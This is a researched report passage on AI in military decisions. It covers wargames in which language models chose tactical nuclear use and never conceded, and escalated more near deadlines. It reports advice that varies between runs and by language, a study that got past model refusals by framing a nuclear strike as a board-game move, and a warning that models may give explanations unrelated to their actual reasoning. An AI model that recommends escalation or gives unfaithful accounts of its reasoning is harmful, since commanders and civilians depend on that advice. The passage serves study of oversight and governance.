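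Payne's three models played 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, announced an intention, and chose an action that could differ from it. They moved simultaneously. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and 76 per cent escalated to threats of strategic nuclear strikes.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Made strategic threats | Reached strategic nuclear war | Won without a deadline | Won with a deadline |
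|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 25% | 38% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 0% | 75% |

The effect of deadlines is the most useful result for anyone testing such a system. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. An army that had tested it only without deadlines would have thought it cautious, perhaps too cautious. No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession, even when it was losing.

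The rules encouraged escalation, however. The side that chose the more severe action generally gained territory, and enough territory won the game. Random accidents could also raise a nuclear-level action by one to three steps, but never lower it. The online critique *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* puts the number of these accidents at 46. Two of the three moves to full strategic war were such accidents, both after GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action. Gemini chose the third deliberately.

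Counting by game also makes nuclear use look more habitual than it was. Payne's games lasted nearly 16 turns on average, which gave the two sides about 31 moves between them. If each move had only a 2 per cent chance of being a nuclear strike, independently of the rest, the share of games with at least one strike would be

1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 0.47

or almost half. The 95 per cent in Payne's games is still high, but it doesn't mean that a model asked for advice once would recommend a nuclear strike 95 per cent of the time.

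Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked for advice one decision at a time and got much milder answers. They gave eight models 151 scenarios in many variations and collected about 380,000 responses. In the crisis scenarios, the models recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time. They recommended either threatening or using them in 8 to 23 per cent of responses, depending on the model.

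The models' answers also varied between runs. Jensen and colleagues asked each model every question five times, and all five answers matched for only 43 per cent of the crisis questions. For 24 per cent, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A staff officer who asked only once would not see this variation. The models also chose nuclear options more often when advising North Korea (31 per cent) than when advising the United States (10 per cent), though some difference may be appropriate because countries have different nuclear policies.

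A model's advice can even depend on the language of the question. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had nine models advise an imaginary country that was certain to win if it launched a nuclear weapon at a defenceless opponent. Five recommended launching in most or all conditions. When the two sides were evenly matched, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended it in 93 per cent of runs in English and 17 per cent in Japanese. The prompt never mentioned civilians, but the model often brought up harm to people when it reasoned in Japanese.

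There are at least two plausible explanations for the escalation. Panda and Reddie blame the texts from which models learn, because the classic works on nuclear strategy discuss threats and resolve much more than backing down or accepting defeat. League and Dawson suspect the design of the games. In their own simulation, two nuclear-armed states found ways out of a border crisis, and did so again after one of them received new tactical weapons. The nuclear strikes began only when League and Dawson told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms. They ran the simulation only a few times, and their players could also propose any move instead of picking from a list, so they can't say which difference from Payne's design mattered.

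If League and Dawson are right, their result supports Goldfarb and Lindsay, because the outcome depended on the goal a person had supplied. But it would be only mildly reassuring, because real governments do tell their staffs to win disputes.

Panda and Reddie stress that these simulations can't show how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. The simulations also can't show how often a model would give dangerous advice in a real headquarters, where it would have different instructions, secret documents, and officers arguing with it. Several models refused to answer when Touchent asked directly about a nuclear strike, so he presented the decision as a move in a board game. A model that launches a strike in the game might therefore refuse to do so outside it.

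It is hard even to say whether the models escalate too much. Jensen and colleagues had neither human answers nor correct answers to compare the models' answers with. An earlier study they cite found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts in a simulated conflict between the United States and China. But RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* describes simulations in which nuclear use usually stayed limited and the most common results were stalemates, pauses or hard bargaining.

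Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that no wargame using language models should inform military planning or crisis response without an auditable safety case, a documented argument, open to inspection, that the system is safe for that use. He would use such games to look for failures, which is the right use for them because one game is enough to show that a model changes its behaviour near a deadline, but even 1,000 calm games can't establish that it is safe.

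### Advice that a commander cannot follow

DARPA promised in 1983 that expert systems would explain their reasoning. Their successors are far more capable, but their recommendations are much harder to explain. Hill and Blair think this problem will get worse as military AI becomes more creative, because its best ideas may look like mistakes. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts at first took for an error but that turned out to be pivotal.

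A commander who receives such a recommendation has to decide whether it is brilliant or wrong, and it may look the same either way. Asking for an explanation may not help. Hill and Blair warn that a model can give a plausible account that has little to do with how it reached its answer, which would make the commander more confident without good reason. Go players could at least finish the game and see who won, but a general can't fight the battle again if the recommendation turns out to be wrong.

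Officers have sometimes followed a plan they thought was reckless. In 1863, during the American Civil War, Ulysses Grant decided to leave his supply lines and attack Vicksburg from the rear. His subordinate William Sherman expected a disaster but obeyed, and the plan worked. Hill and Blair conclude that trust can come from results instead of explanations. But Sherman knew Grant, had seen him command, and could argue with him. To be trusted in the same way, a model would need a record in similar situations, and nobody has such a record for a war that hasn't happened.

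Jensen and colleagues warn that tests of crisis escalation alone may not predict how a model will answer other questions about nuclear policy. In their crisis scenarios, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro advised against any escalation in 58 per cent of its answers, more often than any other model. But on arms control, it advised against cooperating in 69 per cent of its answers, the second-highest share.

Hill and Blair propose that several independently developed AI systems analyse the same problem, as artillery crews compare separate calculations before they fire. If the systems agreed, the recommendation would go to the commander, and if they disagreed, a person would investigate. This should catch errors peculiar to one system, but it would do little about errors the systems share, and models trained on the same books on nuclear strategy may share many. The check could also screen out the ideas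 Hill and Blair most want to keep, because the other systems may reject a move that no human expert would think of.

Models might normally disagree in a nuclear crisis. Jensen and colleagues compared their eight models in pairs, and 27 of the 28 pairs differed significantly in their answers to the escalation questions. A president with ten minutes to decide could spend several of them finding out why the models disagreed.

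## What keeps human review effective, and do the rules require it?

Telling people to check a machine does very little by itself. Skitka's students made about as many errors with the word "Verify" beside each instruction as without it. Review improves more when reviewers have seen the machine fail, when they can check an answer quickly, and when somebody measures how many mistakes they catch. Most of the evidence comes from students, doctors and people searching for objects in pictures, so nobody knows how large the benefits would be in a war. The rules on military AI mostly call for training and an unspecified amount of human judgement, and the main American directive doesn't cover software that recommends targets.

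### Training on the machine's mistakes

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, studied 24 people who ran a simulated control system with a program that diagnosed faults. Some saw the program make wrong diagnoses during training, while the others were only told that it could fail. Those who had seen the mistakes later looked up more of the readings needed to verify a diagnosis, though they still checked too few.

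General lessons about AI may give less protection. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, ran a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had each completed 20 hours of AI training. The doctors worked through six written cases with advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, the researchers put errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored about 73 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for the doctors who received sound advice. Part of that gap exists because sound advice helped the second group. The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so the course may have helped somewhat, but it clearly didn't fully protect the doctors from bad advice.

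The West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than civilians did, and Kahn and colleagues think their training may be a reason, though they can't prove it. Training on a particular system may matter more than training on AI in general. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) contrasts the US Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis, the combat system on its cruisers and destroyers. It describes the Army's approach as biased towards the system and the Navy's as biased towards the human. The Patriot shootdowns in Iraq make the Navy's approach look better, but the crew of the USS Vincennes, an Aegis ship, overruled a correct identification.

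Analysts' training can also go out of date. Developers replace a language model with a newly trained one instead of patching it, so an analyst who spent a month learning the old model's mistakes may not recognise the new one's. An army would need to repeat the training with each new version, and it can only teach analysts to spot mistakes it has already found.

### Judging first, and taking time

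Reviewers who have to commit to an answer before they see the machine's must look at the evidence. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people to choose ingredient swaps that would cut the carbohydrates in a meal, with advice from a simulated AI. Some had to decide before the advice appeared, some had to click to see it, and some had to wait for it. Taken together, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation, though they didn't eliminate it. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, which makes it harder to persuade a busy headquarters to use them.

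As an invented example, suppose an analyst working alone correctly identifies 80 per cent of vehicles as military or civilian, her software gets 95 per cent right, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 100 cases the software makes five mistakes, and she disagrees with four of them. She also disagrees with the software in 19 cases where it is right. She has to recheck all 23 cases to find the four mistakes, and she needs better evidence than she had the first time. Accuracy would fall to 80 per cent if she always kept her own answer, and her first judgement would have achieved nothing if she always deferred to the software, as Holbrook's drone operators did in most disagreements.

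A minimum review time is simpler to impose. It works mainly as a limit on the number of targets. For the 20 reviewers in the earlier illustration, a five-minute minimum would cap proposals at 2,400 a day, which would stop a commander from demanding 20,000. It wouldn't make reviewers use the time to think, and it is useless against a missile that will arrive in two minutes. There is little direct evidence for such a rule in targeting. The best justification for it is that nobody can examine several sources in 20 seconds.

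### Source data and explanations

People check more when checking is easy. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023), people solved mazes with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. When a maze was hard, people relied less on wrong answers if the explanation made them easy to spot. When the maze was easy enough to solve unaided, the explanation made little difference. This fits the earlier formula for when a check is worthwhile, because a good explanation reduces the effort of checking.

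For a targeting analyst, the equivalent would be the original photograph, its date and the intercepted message, each a click away from the recommendation. The date alone can be valuable, provided commanders don't bypass warnings about it, as they reportedly did before the Minab strike.

Explanations that don't help people check an AI's advice can make human review less effective. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Explanations also gave no clear benefit in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023), which showed 457 American clinicians written cases with chest X-rays. Advice from a deliberately biased AI lowered their diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Accuracy was still 9.1 points lower when they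 also saw images highlighting what the AI had relied on, which should have exposed the bias. The difference between the two figures could be due to chance.

Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 studies in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*. They conclude that explanations often make a system more acceptable without making decisions more accurate. Explanations that are too technical or too simple can reinforce misplaced trust, especially among less experienced people who know little about AI. Romeo and Conti prefer designs that push users to verify the answer themselves. In the Israeli military experiments, explanations led to more thoughtful evaluation, which is a reason to keep using them, although people can still approve the wrong target after thinking carefully.

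### Planted mistakes

Armed forces could copy a method airports use to keep screeners alert. Software called *threat image projection* occasionally inserts a picture of a gun or a bomb into the X-ray of an ordinary bag, then tells the screener whether he caught it. This counters a well-documented tendency to miss things that seldom appear. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues had people look for tools among other objects. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when one picture in 100 did.

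Reviewers of an accurate machine are in the second situation. Suppose that software makes ten mistakes in 1,000 proposals. If supervisors add 40 false proposals of their own, reviewers will meet 50 mistakes in 1,040 cases, or nearly 5 per cent instead of 1 per cent. The supervisors will also learn how well the review works. If reviewers catch only eight of the 40, their true catch rate is probably between 10 and 35 per cent, which is too low for a reliable safeguard. This measure is especially valuable because none of the others produces a catch rate.

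The planted cases have to resemble the software's real mistakes. Otherwise reviewers learn to spot the fakes, and a high score doesn't show that they would catch real errors. Planting errors in a live targeting system is also dangerous, as the simulated attack that appeared on NORAD's screens in 1979 showed. Each false target would need a safeguard against being fired on that no tired officer could bypass. Alternatively, supervisors could run the tests on a copy of the system and accept that reviewers might guess they were being tested. Armed forces could try this cheaply in exercises before deciding whether to use it in operations.

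### Independent sources and limits on use

The false nuclear alarms are the best real-world evidence for using a second source, as long as it can fail independently of the first. Two analysts who read the same outdated database don't meet that condition. Before relying on a confirmation, a reviewer should ask whether one mistake could have produced both reports. In a fast war there may often be no second source, and the force must then decide whether to wait.

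Limits on where a system may operate reduce the number of mistakes that reach a reviewer. An army that has tested its software only at sea might allow it to identify ships in open water but not vehicles in a city. Such limits are probably the strongest protection against unfamiliar conditions, since they don't depend on someone noticing a plausible error. But somebody still has to notice that conditions have changed, and the limits are easiest to waive when a commander most wants to use the system.

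### Reporting mistakes

Incident reporting helps future crews rather than the current one. American aviation has had a confidential reporting system since 1976. It is run by NASA rather than the agency that regulates the airlines, and people who promptly report an unintentional violation get some protection from penalties. Petrov, by contrast, thought his investigators wanted to blame him.

Reporting is a weak check on over-reliance, because people report only the mistakes they notice, and over-reliance consists largely of not noticing them. A pilot usually knows when two aircraft have nearly collided, but an officer who approved a strike on the wrong building may never find out. Armed forces would therefore also need to check a random sample of past approvals. Washington Technology found little evidence that the Pentagon was monitoring how AI tools affected their users, and a former senior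 military official suggested that the urgency of deployment might be the reason.

### Can a human check make a bad system look acceptable?

The legal scholar Ben Green thinks that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies, mostly for civilian uses, and argued that people are generally unable to do what the policies expect. The policies give governments a reason to adopt faulty or controversial software, because a person will supposedly catch its mistakes. That person may also take the blame for them, becoming what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash.

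This is Ornstein's false sense of security again, except that the source of the false confidence is the human instead of the computer.

Weak review can still be better than none. In the earlier illustration, reviewers who caught a fifth of the errors prevented 40 wrong strikes a day. A named officer also has a reason to refuse an illegal order, and a court can punish her if she doesn't. These are good reasons to keep a reviewer, but they don't justify adopting software that would be unacceptable without one. If a government buys a worse system because it expects people to catch the mistakes, the additional wrong strikes may outnumber the 40 prevented.

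Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review before adoption. He doesn't propose removing people. Armed forces could gather much of the evidence by planting mistakes and recording whether reviewers catch them. Public review is harder for them, because an enemy could exploit the errors that reviewers miss. A legislative committee with access to secret results could do part of that review.

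### The American directive

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires some of these measures. It calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", realistic testing, an interface that trained operators can readily understand, and training in what the system can and can't do. An autonomous weapon must also keep its engagements within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or request further instructions. The requirements are sensible, but the word "appropriate" leaves a good deal to the officials who apply it. A fixed rule could easily be worse, because the right amount of human involvement differs between a gun that shoots down missiles and a drone over a town.

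Rosen and Anderson-Samways read the directive as leaving out decision-support software, and they propose extending it to close that gap. For each engagement in which AI generated or recommended the target, a named person in the chain of command would be accountable, and operators would carefully review the target at every stage. The military would keep logs and a readable record of the software's reasoning, and lawyers would review the software as they review a weapon. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also want more testing before the department finishes the standard assessment framework that Congress has required.

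Their proposal is clearly better than having no specific rule, but it leaves out the staff time that careful review would need. If 1,000 targets a day each went through four stages with 12 minutes at each, the reviewers would need 48,000 minutes, or 80 people working ten-hour days. Under a rule that doesn't specify the staff or the time, each target could get four signatures without getting any more thought. Extending the directive to all software that analyses intelligence would also cover many harmless programs. Restricting the new duties to software that nominates or ranks targets would avoid most of that problem.

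The laws of war require an attacker to take feasible precautions, including steps to verify that a target is military. This rule applies whether an analyst or a decision-support system proposed the target, but it doesn't specify how a reviewer should check the system's work.

Most changes in 2026 have been aimed at faster adoption. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services allow "any lawful use". The directive's 2023 definitions were still in place in July, when Tan wanted them updated. Hegseth then proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and two months later the project's leaders set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The new command could write better training and reporting procedures for the whole force, but the deadlines don't guarantee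 that it will.

### Voluntary principles and the UN talks

The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), an American initiative, is broader than the directive because it covers military AI in general, including decision support. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024, according to Kahn and colleagues. It calls for training so that people who use or approve AI understand its limits and can "mitigate the risk of automation bias". It also calls for well-defined uses, testing, and methods and data sources that defence staff can audit.

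This comes closer than any other international text to reflecting the evidence on over-reliance, but it isn't binding. It also doesn't require a country to show that its training works, so an army could comply by giving operators a slide presentation. Bahner's results suggest that training should at least let operators experience the system being wrong.

Negotiators at the United Nations have tried to agree on firmer rules through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons, whose members decide by consensus. In May 2025, a draft from the convention's expert group included a duty to "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". By the middle of the convention's review conference in November 2026, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States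 support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

The conference did not agree to negotiate a binding protocol. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that a clear majority began the week in favour of negotiating one by 2028. By Thursday, alternatives such as "consider and formulate" had appeared beside "negotiate". Early on Saturday Russia was still objecting to "negotiate" and to any mention of "prohibitions and restrictions", and by 3.30 a.m. both had been removed. The states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling whether it would be binding. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) likewise attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition.

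Løvold supports a treaty. One could defend the outcome by arguing that the laws of war already apply to new weapons, and that a treaty without the United States and Russia would leave out two of the countries that matter most. But those laws are general and don't specify how much checking is enough. The majority could negotiate elsewhere, as supporters of a ban on landmines did in the 1990s. The resulting treaty changed the behaviour of many countries, though the United States, Russia and China never joined.

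Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover the software involved in most of the cases from recent wars. If a person approves every strike, a state can argue that the weapon isn't autonomous, even if that person examined very little.

### Human control of nuclear launch

Governments have been more willing to make commitments about nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use them. The following month an American defence law made it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's decision on nuclear use.

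These commitments are worth having because they rule out the computer that Senator Tsongas feared in 1984, at least for launching nuclear missiles, and because they show that China and the United States can agree on something in this area. But neither government can inspect the other's software, and a leader could withdraw the joint statement at any time.

They also protect the final decision much better than the steps leading up to it. A president could make the decision in person after software had detected the attack, estimated its size, judged the enemy's intentions and drawn up the options. That would satisfy the promise but leave software to do nearly all the evaluation that Ornstein and his colleagues worried about. The American *Nuclear Posture Review* of 2022 went further and committed to keeping a human in the loop for actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's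 decision. An early version of the Political Declaration contained similar language, but the final version dropped it.

The word "informing" matters because officers identified the 1979 warning as false by comparing it with data from separate sensors. A useful nuclear commitment would preserve that comparison by requiring two things that a promise about the final decision does not: people who can read the original sensor data, and a rule that no single system can confirm its own warning.

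### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Limits on military use of AI became the subject of a lawsuit in 2026. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits were purely contractual, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the military was using the model.

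In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Hegseth set a deadline of 27 February 2026. When Anthropic refused, he declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label officials normally use for foreign adversaries, and moved to exclude its products from military systems.

Anthropic's case on autonomous weapons was mainly about reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for this work, given the consequences of a mistake. He said the proposed limits came from knowledge of how the models fail, not from doubts about the department's military expertise. He accepted that the department makes military decisions, said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation, and offered to help it move to another supplier. Anthropic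 also objected on moral grounds, believing that abandoning the limits would betray its founding purpose.

The Pentagon argued that a supplier should not be able to veto lawful operations. According to Emil Michael, the official who led its negotiations, Anthropic suggested in December 2025 that the department could call in real time to ask for an exception. No commander would want to depend on that during an attack. Michael also feared that the company might alter or disable its model. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, similarly defends the Pentagon by arguing that a supplier's control over lawful uses of essential software creates operational uncertainty. On this view, elected leaders and the officers under them are responsible for how the country fights, and a company that dislikes their choices can decline the contract.

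The Pentagon has the better argument about who should decide, but Anthropic has the better one about what the decision should depend on, because software can do a lawful task badly. The department tests new versions of Claude with prompts that imitate real tasks before approving them, so it wasn't relying solely on the company's opinion. But these tests measure the model's answers, not whether an officer with 300 targets to approve will notice the wrong ones.

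The two prohibited uses also did not include compiling target lists, the use most relevant to the wars of 2026. An Anthropic official told Washington Technology that the company's chief worry was that it had not validated the model for this task. The ban on autonomous warfare apparently allowed it as long as people approved the strikes. Anthropic could therefore have won the dispute without reviewers getting any more time.

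The courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's response. On 27 August the California court ruled for Anthropic and called the government's measures unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. It found that Anthropic had no way to access or change a model already running on military systems, and that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under a broader law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) summarises the reasoning. The majority held that the law covers anyone who might manipulate a product so as to deny its function, whatever the motive, and that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the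 law was aimed at subversion and deceit, not at a supplier that openly enforces its terms, and warned that the next supplier would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

Neither court decided whether Claude was reliable enough for autonomous weapons. Vincent (2026) reports in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* that 17 former officials criticised the department for never examining the specific risks of the two uses it was demanding. Their brief supports Anthropic's 13 October request for the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree.

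Meanwhile the Pentagon stopped using Claude, according to an early October BBC report relayed in Korean by 정 (2026) in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*. Removal took about two months longer than planned because so many systems contained the model, and the department expanded its work with OpenAI, Google and xAI. A supplier's terms are therefore a fragile safeguard, since a customer as large as the Pentagon can find another supplier. Companies that have watched this dispute may also be slower to tell the military which tasks their models do badly, which would make human review less effective.

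### Which rules require which measures

The UN talks have produced no binding text, and the nuclear commitments keep a person in the decision but specify none of the nine measures. The table therefore compares the American directive, the Political Declaration, and the changes that Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose for decision support.

| Measure | Directive 3000.09 (weapon systems) | Political Declaration (voluntary) | Rosen and Anderson-Samways (proposal) |
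|---|---|---|---|
| Training that includes the system's errors | Training on capabilities and limits | Training on limits and automation bias | Training on the ways systems fail |
| Judging before seeing the advice | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Showing source data | Not specified | Data sources that defence staff can audit | Logs that make outputs auditable |
| Explanations | Understandable interface and clear system status | Transparent methods and documentation | Readable record of the software's reasoning |
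| Planted test errors for reviewers | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Independent second source | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Minimum review time | Not specified | Not specified | Careful review at each stage, with no minimum |
| Limits on where a system may be used | Limits on the time and area of engagements | Well-defined uses | Not specified |
| Incident reporting | Not specified | Not specified | Logging, with no reporting system |
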